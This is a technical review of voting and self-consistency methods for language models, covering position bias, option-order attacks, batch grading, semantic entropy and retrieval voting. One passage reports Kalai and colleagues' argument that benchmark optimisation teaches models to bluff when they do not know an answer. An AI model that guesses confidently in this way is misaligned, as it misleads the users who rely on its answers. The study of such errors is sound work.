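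Averaged over 20 models, PriDe reduced bias more than rotation or all orders did with the same small amount of computation. The estimated prior barely changed whether it came from 2% or 20% of the questions. It also transferred fairly well between subjects, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different. PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, usually to one of the model's top two options. Rotation also changed some confident answers.

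PriDe applies one prior to every question, which is a weakness because, as we have seen, the same model can have quite different biases on different material. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025) measured how much the probability of each option varied across orders in three small models. PriDe nearly tripled this variance on average, although it raised accuracy in the original order. It may therefore work well for correcting a test score but poorly for making individual answers consistent.

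### Measured gains and the cost of extra calls

In *Hearing the Order*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) compared voting over rotations with voting over all orders on six models that answer questions about sound recordings. They ran the models at temperature 0 and counted the top answers as votes. The table shows accuracy on the 815 four-option questions they used from MMAR, a test of reasoning about everyday sounds, speech and music.

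| Model | One order | Four rotations | All 24 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 43.2% | 48.6% | 51.5% |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 44.1% | 49.2% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 51.5% | 55.2% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 53.3% | 55.2% | 56.7% |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 60.0% | 62.2% | 62.3% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 64.5% | 66.6% | 68.0% |

On three other tests, voting over the four rotations improved accuracy in all 24 combinations of model and test, by 2.7 points on average. Voting over all possible orders raised the average gain to 4.2 points but required six times as many calls. For most purposes, the four rotations look like the better choice.

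Some of this gain may come from voting itself rather than from removing position bias. Reordering a prompt also changes the model's answer in irregular ways, much as sampling does, and voting removes scattered errors whatever their source. A comparison with the same number of sampled votes in one fixed order would separate the two effects, but Lin and colleagues did not run one.

Guda and colleagues averaged probabilities over up to 24 orders per question instead of counting answers. The results varied widely. On QASC, a set of science questions with eight options, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 48.9% to 83.7% and Phi-2's from 63.0% to 93.3%. On medical questions, all three models gained only about one point, probably because they lacked the knowledge, which reordering can't supply. On ARC-Challenge, Phi-2 fell from 55.2% to 45.5%, and Guda and colleagues do not explain why.

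Zong, Yu and colleagues (2023) report a less favorable result in *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*. They found that a majority vote over all orders helped somewhat but left accuracy below that of the original order. The difference may be due to the models, most of which were small open ones from 2023, or to the voting method. This result and the Phi-2 result are reasons to test the method on the intended model before adopting it.

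The extra calls need not cost their full price. In a model with a causal mask, the tokens of the question cannot draw on the options that follow, so the model's internal numbers for the question are the same in every order. Guda and colleagues compute these once, store them, and process only the options anew. If the question (with any accompanying passage) has *q* tokens, the options have *o* tokens and there are *k* orders, the share of tokens saved is

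$$\frac{(k-1)\,q}{k\,(q+o)}$$

For a question of 100 tokens, options totalling 60 tokens and four orders, the saving in tokens processed is 47%. Adding a passage of 1,000 tokens raises it to 71%. In the experiments, the saving was between 36% and 55%. Running time fell by 84% to 95%, presumably because the software also processed the orders in parallel. The method requires the question to come before the options.

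### Two answers before a judge

Two responses can be shown in only two orders, so a judge can see both in two calls. Under a common rule, a response wins only if the judge prefers it both times, and the result is a tie if the verdicts disagree. A third call cannot break the tie fairly, because it must repeat one of the two orders and would favour whichever response that order helps.

The rule turns position bias into ties, which is safe but can waste a lot of information. For example, in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred whichever of two summaries came second. According to their fitted model, a summary would typically win in both orders only if the judge would favour it by more than 110 to 1 without position bias. A smaller difference in quality would end in a tie, even if it were real. Averaging a summary's log-odds over the two orders would recover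 the difference, because the position term in the fitted model has opposite signs in the two orders and cancels.

If the model gives the same verdict in both orders, position did not decide it, but the verdict may still be wrong. If the aim is only to compare two systems over thousands of pairs, one call per pair in a random order is often enough. The random order makes an additive bias favour each system about equally often, although many individual verdicts will still depend on the order.

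### Rankings

Some tasks ask for a complete ranking, for instance of search results by relevance, and two rankings of a long list are rarely identical. Counting identical answers is then useless. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, developed permutation self-consistency for this case. The software shuffles the list several times, obtains one ranking from each shuffled prompt, and returns the central ranking, which has the smallest total distance to all of them:

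$$\hat{\sigma} = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{m} d(\sigma, \sigma_i)$$

A common choice for the distance *d* is the number of pairs that two rankings place in opposite order. Suppose three shuffled prompts yield the rankings XYZ, YXZ and XZY. XYZ differs from each of the other two in one pair, so its total distance is 2. Every other ranking has a larger total, so XYZ is the result. It also agrees with the majority on every pair, since X is above Y in two rankings, Y is above Z in two, and X is above Z in all three.

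Tang and colleagues proved that the central ranking converges to the true ranking if the model's rankings are random variations on the true one. The proof doesn't cover errors that the model makes in every order, such as rating a long document too highly wherever it appears. In tests of three now-old models on five sorting and search datasets, scores showed relative gains over a single ranking of up to 34–52% for Mistral, 7–18% for GPT-3.5 and 8–16% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

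### Choosing among 160 candidates

Models choose less accurately from long lists because their preference for early positions becomes stronger and because many candidates are harder to compare. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Llama-3.1-8B identified the right passage 95.3% of the time among five candidates and 62.2% of the time among 160. Larger models also lost accuracy. On a test of medical diagnosis, GPT-5.4 scored 98.5% with five candidates, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640.

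The study tried two ways to reorganise the task. Regrouping works like a knockout tournament. The software splits the candidates into small groups, the model picks one from each, and the winners form new groups until one remains. Shuffling shows the model the whole list in several random orders and collects the winners. If the winners differ, the model compares them in one final call and picks one, so the result isn't decided by counting votes.

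| Method, Llama-3.1-8B, 160 passages | Accuracy | Calls per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over the list | 57.5% | 1 | 2.5 |
| Shuffled lists with a final comparison | 76.5% | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| Regrouping | 71.0% | 42 | 6.0 |

The total of 42 calls is consistent with groups of five, which would give 32 groups in the first round, then 7, 2 and 1. These calls take less time than the six calls of the shuffling method because the prompts are short and the groups in each round can run in parallel. With regrouping, though, a correct candidate eliminated in the first round cannot return.

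A rough calculation suggests that a plain majority vote would often miss a right candidate that won in only one order, whereas the final comparison gives it another chance on a short list. On the medical task, Llama-3.1-8B made 81% of its choices from the first fifth of the list. Over five random orders, the right candidate has a 67% chance of landing in that fifth at least once, but only a 6% chance of landing there in three or more of the orders.

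Another result in *Overwhelmed by Choice* casts doubt on the size of the gain from shuffling. In a repetition with five random seeds and the same model, dataset and number of candidates, accuracy averaged 54.4% and hardly varied between seeds. This is below even the single pass and is inconsistent with the 76.5% in the comparison. The settings may have differed in some way that the paper does not mention. Using more shuffles also did not reliably help on long lists.

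### Grading 25 items in one prompt

To save money, developers often put many unrelated items into one prompt and ask for a verdict on each. The verdict on an item then depends on both its position and the items around it. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters grade 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25. One student answer said that an organism's optimum condition lies within its range of tolerance. The human grader marked it correct, and so did one model when it graded the answer alone. In two of three random batches, the same model called it only partly correct.

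Reassigning all items to new random batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions on whether comments were harmful and whether student answers were correct. Changes that should not matter, such as renaming the items or rewording the instruction, changed at most 8.4%. New batches changed under 4% of the star ratings of reviews, a much easier task. Overall accuracy hardly moved, so an ordinary test against human labels would not have revealed the problem.

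Xie and Alanwar then kept the members of each batch together, graded every batch in nine different orders, and took a majority vote for each item. They compared the votes from two batches that contained the same item.

| Orders per batch | Changed decisions that remain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 71–76% |
| 5 | 60–69% |
| 9 | 52–60% |

Part of the reason is that reordering does not change which items share the prompt. The other items and the verdicts the model has already written both influence its next verdict. But even if the choice of which items share the prompt had no effect of its own, voting over nine orders would still leave 42% to 45% of the changes, according to a statistical model that closely predicted the voting results.

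The rest comes from how slowly voting reduces random variation. Decisions change mainly for items whose scores are close to the line between two verdicts. Averaging the scores from nine orders cuts the random part of an item's score to a third, so roughly a third of the changes remain. Counting verdicts instead leaves more changes, because a verdict does not show how close the score was to the line.

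Voting over different batches varies the other items in the batch as well as the order, but the result can still differ from the model's verdict on the item alone. The majority verdict from 15 random batches differed in 8.4% to 17.8% of cases, compared with 10.9% to 19.8% for a single batch. However, for four of the ten combinations of model and task, human labels agreed with the batches in more than half of the disputed cases, so the verdict on the item alone is not necessarily better.

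Grading each item in its own prompt prevents the other items from influencing its grade, and prompt caching makes this affordable. Suppose the instructions are 1,000 tokens, each item is 100 tokens, and the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens. Each item then costs as much as 200 input tokens at the normal price, compared with 1,100 without caching and 140 in an ordinary batch of 25. The shared text must all come before the item, and some providers cache only text above a minimum length.

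### Building consistency into the model

Training a model to answer consistently across orders takes extra computation once, rather than at every question as voting does. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adapts a form of reinforcement learning that draws several answers to a prompt and reinforces those with an above-average reward. The adapted method, PA-GRPO, presents each four-option question in five orders, the four rotations and the reverse of the original. The reverse order was added because rotations leave the options' neighbours mostly unchanged. The reward is averaged across all five orders, so the model gains little from doing well in one favourable order.

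In PA-GRPO, apart from small terms for length and format, an answer earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. It also earns +λ if it matches the most frequent choice across the five orders and −λ if it does not, which rewards agreement even on a wrong answer. If the most frequent choice is wrong, it earns −1 + λ and a right answer earns 1 − λ, so the right answer earns more only if λ is below one. On seven tests with models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, PA-GRPO substantially reduced bias and kept overall performance high.

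Guda and colleagues trained without labelled answers. They adjusted a small set of added parameters to reduce how much each option's probability varied across orders. A model could reduce this variance by giving every option the same probability, so they added a penalty for spreading probability evenly. The variance fell by 58% on average. After training, the model needs only one call per question, but neither kind of training guarantees the same answer in every order.

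Changing the architecture can provide that guarantee. Methods such as PINE and RoToR alter the attention mask or the position numbers so that the model no longer treats the options as a sequence. For batches of unrelated items, a mask can hide each item from the others. These changes require access to the model's internals, so customers who can only send prompts to a commercial service have to rely on reordering.

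### When someone else controls the order

Average accuracy is the right measure when the order is accidental. It says little about a case in which a seller, a test author or an attacker chooses the order. Zong and colleagues therefore measured worst-order accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every order they could try:

$$W = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_\pi M_i(\pi)$$

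with *M<sub>i</sub>*(π) equal to one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, as before. Their program went through the orders of each question until the model made a mistake.

| Model and test (number of options) | Usual order | Worst order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU (4) | 64.8% | 40.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, BoolQ (2) | 87.9% | 81.4% |
| Llama-2-70B, MMLU (4) | 64.7% | 33.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU (4) | 40.9% | 6.2% |
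| Llama-2-7B, BoolQ (2) | 61.8% | 8.2% |

The correct answers in MMLU are spread fairly evenly over the four positions, so accuracy in the usual order is a good estimate of average accuracy over all orders. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an attacker who knew the answers could have turned about a quarter of all questions from right to wrong just by reordering the options. Zong and colleagues stress that many results are below the 25% expected by chance with four options. That comparison is too harsh, since a model that guesses afresh in each order would almost never be right in all 24 orders.

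They also conclude that position bias cannot explain the drop. Llama-2-7B scored above 25% whichever of the four positions the right option was fixed in, so they attribute the much lower worst-order score to the arrangement of the wrong options. This does not follow, because a worst order chosen separately for each question can, as noted earlier, lower the score far more than any fixed position does. Even if the model simply favors the first option, the arrangement of the wrong options matters, because it determines whether a strong or a weak one gets that advantage.

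An attack on position alone is easier because it needs no search. Jeong and colleagues measured which positions Claude 3 Haiku seldom chose, then put the right answers there. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.0% to 53.3%. A test author could also raise a model's score by putting the right answers in the positions it chooses most often.

The simplest defence is to randomly shuffle the submitted options before the model receives them. Their original order then does not affect the expected accuracy, which is the average over all orders. Suppose a model gets a question wrong in three of the 24 possible orders. An attacker who controls the order can cause the mistake every time, but after a random shuffle it occurs 12.5% of the time.

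Shuffling the options doesn't make a single answer reliable, and an attacker who can resubmit the question gets a new random order each time. In this example, the chance of at least one mistake in ten attempts is 74%. A majority vote over nine random orders would be right more than 99% of the time on each attempt. Sorting the options alphabetically would also make the submitted order irrelevant, but an attacker could then word an option so that it sorts into the favoured position.

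Voting over different orders does not protect against changes to the content. A seller can still write a more persuasive description or list the same product several times under different names, and in batch grading an attacker may be able to choose which other items are graded alongside a given one. Shuffling can also discard useful information. If a search engine has sorted its results by relevance, a shopping agent that shuffles them removes the seller's influence over the order but also loses evidence about which result to choose.

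## Voting as a remedy for hallucination

Changing the order of the options is possible only when there are options. Many hallucinations occur in text that a model writes freely, such as a date, a diagnosis or a biography. The usual way to vote on such text is to sample several answers and keep what they have in common. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A program can tell which answers agree with one another.
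2. Invented content differs from sample to sample.
3. The true answer occurs more often than any single false one.
4. The system may decline to answer when agreement is low.

Here are three hypothetical questions, each with ten samples:

| Question | Ten samples | Result of the vote | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did a certain small museum open? | the right date four times, six other dates once each | the right date | 40% |
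| How long can a goldfish remember something? | "a few seconds" nine times, "months" once | "a few seconds", a popular misconception | 90% |
| What is the birthday of a person whose birthday was not in the training data? | ten different dates | a ten-way tie | 10% |

The museum question fits the argument, because each invented date gets only one vote. On the goldfish question, the model gives nearly the same false answer each time, so that answer wins the vote. On the birthday question, the model has no true answer to find. A program that must return an answer will still pick one of the ten dates, and a user who knows that the date came from a vote may trust it more than a single guess.

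Declining to answer when too few samples agree prevents a wrong answer to the birthday question but not to the goldfish question, where 90% of the samples agree on the misconception. If the system answers only when at least half of the samples agree, it accepts the misconception and rejects the correct museum date, which has 40% agreement. A threshold of 30% accepts both, as does any other threshold low enough to accept the museum date.

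### Deciding whether two answers agree

In free text, the same answer can take many forms, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". Farquhar and colleagues therefore group answers by meaning. They put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, which means that if either is true in the context of the question, the other must be true too. The software compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. They use a language model, GPT-3.5 in most of their work, to test for entailment.

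This test can be too strict. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered 1998 in one sample and 1 October 1998 in two others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the software put them in two groups and flagged the answer as a likely invention, although both versions were correct. Whether they count as the same answer depends on what the user wanted to know.

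Longer texts can agree in part, so they have to be split into claims. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other biographical coverage online, and extracted 150 factual claims. A model then wrote questions to which each claim could be the answer. Questions kept the comparison on one topic, whereas regenerated sentences might have differed only because one described the person's family and another their career. GPT-4 answered every question three more times, and the software checked whether the new answers matched the claim. This method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

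Another option is universal self-consistency, used in the long-text experiments, in which a model selects the most consistent sample. Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, found that this method often got worse as the number of samples grew. With Llama 3.1-8B, it lost about two points on a programming test. Large sets of long answers can also exceed the selecting model's context window.

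An alternative method measures agreement between answers in representation space. An embedding model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The method groups similar lists, takes the largest group, and returns the answer whose list is closest to the group's centre. No model has to read all the answers together, so the method could handle as many as 256 samples. Compared with a randomly chosen sample, the selected answer scored up to 17 points higher on mathematics problems, up to 4 points higher on programming, and about 1 point higher on word overlap for news summaries.

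None of these tasks tests for invented facts, though, and embeddings may miss small factual differences. Two biographies that differ only in a year of birth are very similar texts, so the largest group could contain both the true and the false version, and the answer nearest its centre could be either. Comparing answers claim by claim is slower but distinguishes such details.

### Measuring how much the answers vary

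*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) was an early method that used variation between samples to find invented content. It samples several more passages from the same prompt and checks how far they support each sentence of the original. It needs no outside source or access to the model's internals. According to *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), a review of such methods, the comparison can use word sequences, embeddings, question answering, a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, or a prompted language model. Prompting a language model worked best but required a lot of computation. The tests covered 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about people, and scored whole sentences, even though a sentence can contain both true and false claims.

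Farquhar and colleagues turned the same idea into a single number, semantic entropy. After grouping the samples by meaning, they estimate the probability *P*(*c*) of each group *c* and compute

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c P(c) \ln P(c)$$

A group's probability comes from the token probabilities of its samples. If the provider does not reveal those, the share of samples in the group works about as well. Semantic entropy is zero when all samples mean the same thing. With ten samples, it cannot exceed ln 10, or about 2.30, which is the value for the birthday question. The museum question has an entropy of 1.75, and the goldfish question has an entropy of 0.33.

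Entropy measures how scattered the answers are, not whether they are correct. If the six wrong museum samples had all named the same date, the entropy would have dropped from 1.75 to 0.67, which would have looked more reassuring, but the vote would have returned the wrong date.

Farquhar and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well entropy identifies errors. Suppose we draw at random one question that the model answered correctly and one that it answered wrongly. AUROC is the probability that the method gives the correct answer higher confidence (here, lower entropy), with a tie counting as half. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means that the method tends to give wrong answers higher confidence than correct ones.

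Semantic entropy with ten samples had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and dataset. The entropy of the exact wording, which treats every rephrasing as a disagreement, averaged 0.691. A third method, which showed the model its own answers and asked whether the main one was true, averaged 0.698. The models were open, had 7 to 70 billion parameters and were released in 2023. Most questions came without the passages that contained the answers, so the models had to rely on memory.

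Farquhar and colleagues infer from these results that confabulations, their term for arbitrary inventions, are a principal category of error. This inference is reasonable for those models. Confabulations vary by definition, so they satisfy the second premise. How much voting can reduce hallucination in general depends on how many false statements are confabulations.

### Wrong answers that do not vary

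*Too Consistent to Detect* tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats consistently. For each question that a model got wrong, the study drew 15 samples at temperature 0.5 and compared them with the greedily decoded answer. If all 16 answers meant the same thing, it counted the error as stable. It then tested semantic entropy separately on stable errors and on an equal number of errors that varied, with correct answers included for comparison. The table shows the AUROC on science questions (SciQ) and trivia questions (TriviaQA).

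| Model | SciQ, varying errors | SciQ, stable errors | TriviaQA, varying errors | TriviaQA, stable errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, the method goes from ranking 88% of pairs correctly to doing slightly worse than chance. This partly follows from the definition, because the study selected errors that did not vary and then tested a method that looks for variation. A stable error ties with every correct answer that never varies and looks more reliable than a correct answer that sometimes does, so the AUROC can fall below 0.5. A higher sampling temperature would probably have made some of the stable errors vary.

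Methods that use other sources of evidence also got worse, which is more informative. On the same questions, the score for detecting errors from the average probability of the tokens in Llama's answer fell from 0.82 to 0.63. The score for a probe, a small network trained to recognise errors from the model's internal numbers, fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Adding the internal numbers of a second model that had read the same answer raised the probe's score to 0.87. This fits the finding that stable errors often differ between models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error.

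Because AUROC is an average over pairs, its value for a whole test depends on the share of errors that are stable. If both kinds of error are compared with the same correct answers, the two SciQ figures for Llama-3.1-8B give an overall AUROC of 0.84 when one error in ten is stable. The same method scores 0.67 when half of them are. A score measured on a small model may therefore overstate how well the method works on a larger one, whose errors are more often stable.

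### Where the true answer comes from

Since a vote converges on the model's most probable answer, the third premise is a claim about what the model has learned, and Kalai and colleagues explain why some facts are missing. They consider a model that has only been trained to predict text and has had no further training. Their argument turns this generator into a judge of statements. Any statement to which the model assigns more than a certain probability counts as valid, and everything else counts as an error. They test this judge on a mixture of half true and half false statements and prove that, roughly,

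$$\text{share of errors among generated statements} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{share of statements misjudged}$$

The bound assumes that false statements greatly outnumber true ones and that the model's probabilities are reasonably well calibrated. The judge can do well on facts with a pattern, such as spelling, but birthdays have no pattern, so a correct birthday that was absent from the training data looks no different from a wrong one. The generator must then make mistakes unless it declines to answer, and voting cannot recover a fact that the model never learned. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate at least about 20% of birthdays.

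Voting can help most when a model has partial knowledge. Suppose a model gives someone's correct birthday only 10% of the time and otherwise picks at random from the 364 other dates. Each wrong date then has a probability of only about 0.25%, so a vote over 50 samples returns the correct date about 90% of the time.

Real guesses are less evenly spread. One of the three wrong birthdays in the example by Kalai and colleagues was 1 January, and a model may well guess dates like that more often than others. If it answered 1 January 15% of the time and the correct date 10% of the time, voting would usually pick 1 January. So whether the third premise holds depends as much on how the wrong guesses are spread as on how often the model is right.

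Stable errors can come from the way a model works, as well as from misconceptions in the training text, some of which later training removes. Kalai and colleagues link DeepSeek-V3's repeated miscounting of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" to tokens, because a model may receive the word as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as separate letters. Ten repetitions did not correct this error, but a different procedure did. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one D.

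### Choosing an answer and declining to answer

A vote can be used to choose an answer and to decide whether to give one. The original self-consistency procedure always returns the most common answer, however low the agreement. A system that may decline to answer needs a second rule, such as a minimum agreement or a maximum entropy.

Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions. On 600 of them all samples agree on the right answer, and on 100 they all agree on a wrong one. On the other 300 the samples disagree, and a single sample is right on 60 of them while a vote is right on 90. The last three columns show each system's score under different penalties for a wrong answer. A right answer earns one point and a refusal earns nothing.

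| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 660 | 340 | 0 | 660 | 320 | −2,400 |
| Vote, always answers | 690 | 310 | 0 | 690 | 380 | −2,100 |
| Vote, declines when samples scatter | 600 | 100 | 300 | 600 | 500 | −300 |
| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Voting for an answer removes 30 of the 340 errors. Declining to answer removes another 210 but also loses 90 right answers. On this evidence, the ability to decline is the more valuable part of the method, at least where wrong answers are harmful. But with a penalty of 9, the cautious system does worse than one that never answers, because it still makes the 100 stable errors.

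The penalties follow a rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues. A test states a confidence target *t* in its instructions and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. Someone who is right with probability *p* then expects to gain from answering if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which is the case exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 90% gives a penalty of 9. The cautious system is right on 600 of the 700 questions it answers, or 86%, so it falls short of a 90% target.

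If wrong answers carry no penalty, a guess can gain a point but cannot lose one, so a model scores best by always answering. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit. They argue that developers who optimise models for such tests teach them to bluff, just as an exam without deductions teaches students to fill in every blank. With no penalty, the cautious system in the table ranks last of the three that answer questions, and most benchmarks would rank it the same way.

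A voting system can decline to answer even if the underlying model never does, because its decision depends on how much the samples agree. If the model does sometimes decline, the system needs a rule for counting those samples. Suppose four of ten samples are "I don't know", three give the right date, and the other three each give a different wrong date. If refusals count as votes, the system declines. If they are ignored, the right date wins with half of the remaining votes. Counting refusals is safer when errors could do serious harm.

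### How often current models guess

Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer on their own. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on a broad range of subjects and reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), published in November, reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), from late October, reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Progress can be fast, as in the fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September.

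These rates cover only the questions that a model did not answer correctly, so they are higher than the share of all questions that it answered wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. Its rate of 11% on the other 42% means that it gave a wrong answer to about 5% of all questions and declined to answer about 37%. Gemini 4 Argon gave fewer wrong answers (about 2%) but also fewer correct ones (48%).

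A model that guesses on more than half of the questions it cannot answer is an obvious candidate for a filter based on agreement across repeated samples. The published rates do not show how well such a filter would work, because they do not separate wrong guesses that vary between samples from those that repeat. A tester could measure this by asking each missed question ten times and counting how many of the wrong answers recur.

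### VOTE-RAG and documents from Wikipedia

A common way to reduce hallucination is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds relevant documents and the model answers with those documents in its prompt. If the search returns poor documents, the model may add new inventions to the errors it has read. VOTE-RAG, introduced by Xie and Sun (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination on Hallucination in RAG via Ensemble Voting*, tries to prevent this in two stages:

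1. Three copies of a model each write a search query for the question. The software pools the queries and retrieves three paragraphs for each from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.
2. Three copies of the model each read the question and all the retrieved paragraphs, and write an answer without seeing the others' answers. The most frequent answer wins.

The first stage, which Xie and Sun call "retrieval voting", involves no vote because the software keeps every query. They tested the system with Llama-3.1-8B on 500 questions from each of six datasets. The table compares the system with ordinary RAG, which uses one query and one answer, and with DRAG, in which copies of the model debate before answering. Each figure is the percentage of answers that exactly match the expected one.

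| Dataset | Ordinary RAG | VOTE-RAG | DRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (search queries) | 38.2 | 37.2 | 36.8 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8 | 61.1 | 60.8 |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 37.6 | 38.9 | 38.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (facts from several pages) | 14.8 | 28.6 | 28.8 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several pages) | 25.8 | 29.8 | 30.8 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no reasoning) | 62.6 | 61.6 | 69.2 |

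With 500 questions, chance can easily produce differences of two points. In four of the six comparisons with ordinary RAG, the difference is smaller than that, and in two of them VOTE-RAG scored lower. The only large gain, nearly 14 points, is on 2WikiMultihopQA, where the model has to combine facts from several pages. VOTE-RAG gives the model up to nine paragraphs instead of three, and the extra text may explain this gain better than the vote does. Xie and Sun do not report how well a single answer does with the same nine paragraphs, which would settle the question. Iter-RetGen, which alternates between searching and answering without voting, also beat VOTE-RAG on four of the six datasets.

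Using seven voting copies instead of three raised the score slightly, from 61.1 to 63.2 on TriviaQA and from 29.8 to 30.7 on HotpotQA, but also increased the number of search queries. Voting's main advantage over debate is speed, because all the copies in each stage can run at the same time.

Xie and Sun conclude that VOTE-RAG substantially reduces hallucinations caused by retrieval. However, their experiments measured accuracy, which does not distinguish a false answer from an honest refusal because both score zero. The method also has no rule for declining to answer when its three answers differ. All three copies read the same paragraphs, so a false statement there can mislead all of them.

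### Seven models and a medical database

Ahmed Abdeen Hamed and Luis Rocha of Binghamton University have used voting to check medical terms. According to ICT&health's *Seven-AI voting system reduces medical hallucinations* (2026), seven different open models receive the same description of a patient's symptoms in everyday language. Each model must consult an authoritative medical database before it responds, and then independently translates the symptoms into recognised medical concepts with their clinical identifiers. A voting program compares the results. The identifiers largely solve the problem of matching answers, since two models that choose the same concept give the same code.

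In more than 10,000 runs, at least four of the seven models supported about 77% of the outputs, and at least two supported each of the others. According to the researchers, the final output contained no hallucinations. Binghamton University presents the work as a possible way to eliminate false information stated confidently.

The underlying paper is probably the protocol by Hamed and Rocha (2026), which covers a longer process. ChatGPT models first generate statements that link diseases to other biomedical entities. Software then checks the entities against biomedical ontologies (structured lists of accepted terms) and the links against the published literature. Exact matching against an ontology misses synonyms, so open models with access to retrieved documents compare the meanings instead.

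The 77% figure measures agreement, not accuracy. A code can exist in the database and still be wrong for the patient, for example if several models translate chest pain from a strained muscle into the code for angina. A program can prevent most invented terms without voting, by rejecting any code that is not in the database. For the other 23% of outputs, as few as two of the seven models may have agreed, which is a low standard for medicine.

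ICT&health reports no comparison with a single model using the same database, so readers cannot tell how much the vote contributed. The article also points to a better model as an alternative, reporting that hallucination rates on medical questions fell from 15.8% to 1.6% with GPT-5, released in 2025. A useful test would give the same symptom descriptions and database to one of the seven models, to all seven with a vote, and to one strong recent model. Doctors would then check the codes without knowing which system produced them.

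## When the voters share the same error

The classic argument for majority voting is a theorem that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it as the first and simplest of a family of results about when groups decide well. It has three conditions:

1. The group chooses between two options, one of which is right, and the majority decides.
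2. Every voter has the same chance *p* of being right, and *p* is above one half (competence).
3. Whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is (independence).

The majority is then right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, the majority approaches certain error instead. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a simple bound for *N* voters, with *N* odd and *p* above one half:

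$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le e^{-2N(p-1/2)^2}$$

With *p* at 60%, about 230 votes guarantee an error below 1%. With *p* at 55%, the same guarantee takes about 920.

Samples from one model largely satisfy the independence condition as long as the question stays the same. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* treated each model's answers to a question as independent draws with fixed probabilities. For five open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, this reproduced nearly all of the agreement on wrong answers, but for GPT-4.1 on AIME it reproduced only 59% to 78%. The competence condition is the bigger problem, since a model that is right 70% of the time on average can still have only a 20% chance of answering a particular question correctly.

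### Error correlation and the effective number of votes

Over a whole test, this variation in difficulty makes the voters' errors correlated. If one sample gets a question wrong, the question is probably hard for the model, so the next sample is more likely to be wrong too. Let *q* be the chance of a right answer on a given question and *p* its average over all questions. The error correlation *r* between two samples is then

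$$r = \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{p(1-p)}$$

The correlation is zero if the model has the same chance of being right on every question, and one if its answers to each question are either always right or always wrong. In the earlier example, where the model is always right on 60% of the questions and has a 25% chance of being right on the rest, the correlation is 0.64.

Correlation limits how much the share of right votes settles down as votes are added. With *N* votes, this share varies as much as it would with

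$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,r}$$

independent votes. This is the effective number of votes. Eight votes at *r* = 0.3 are worth about 2.6, a hundred are worth 3.3, and no number of votes is worth more than 1/*r*.

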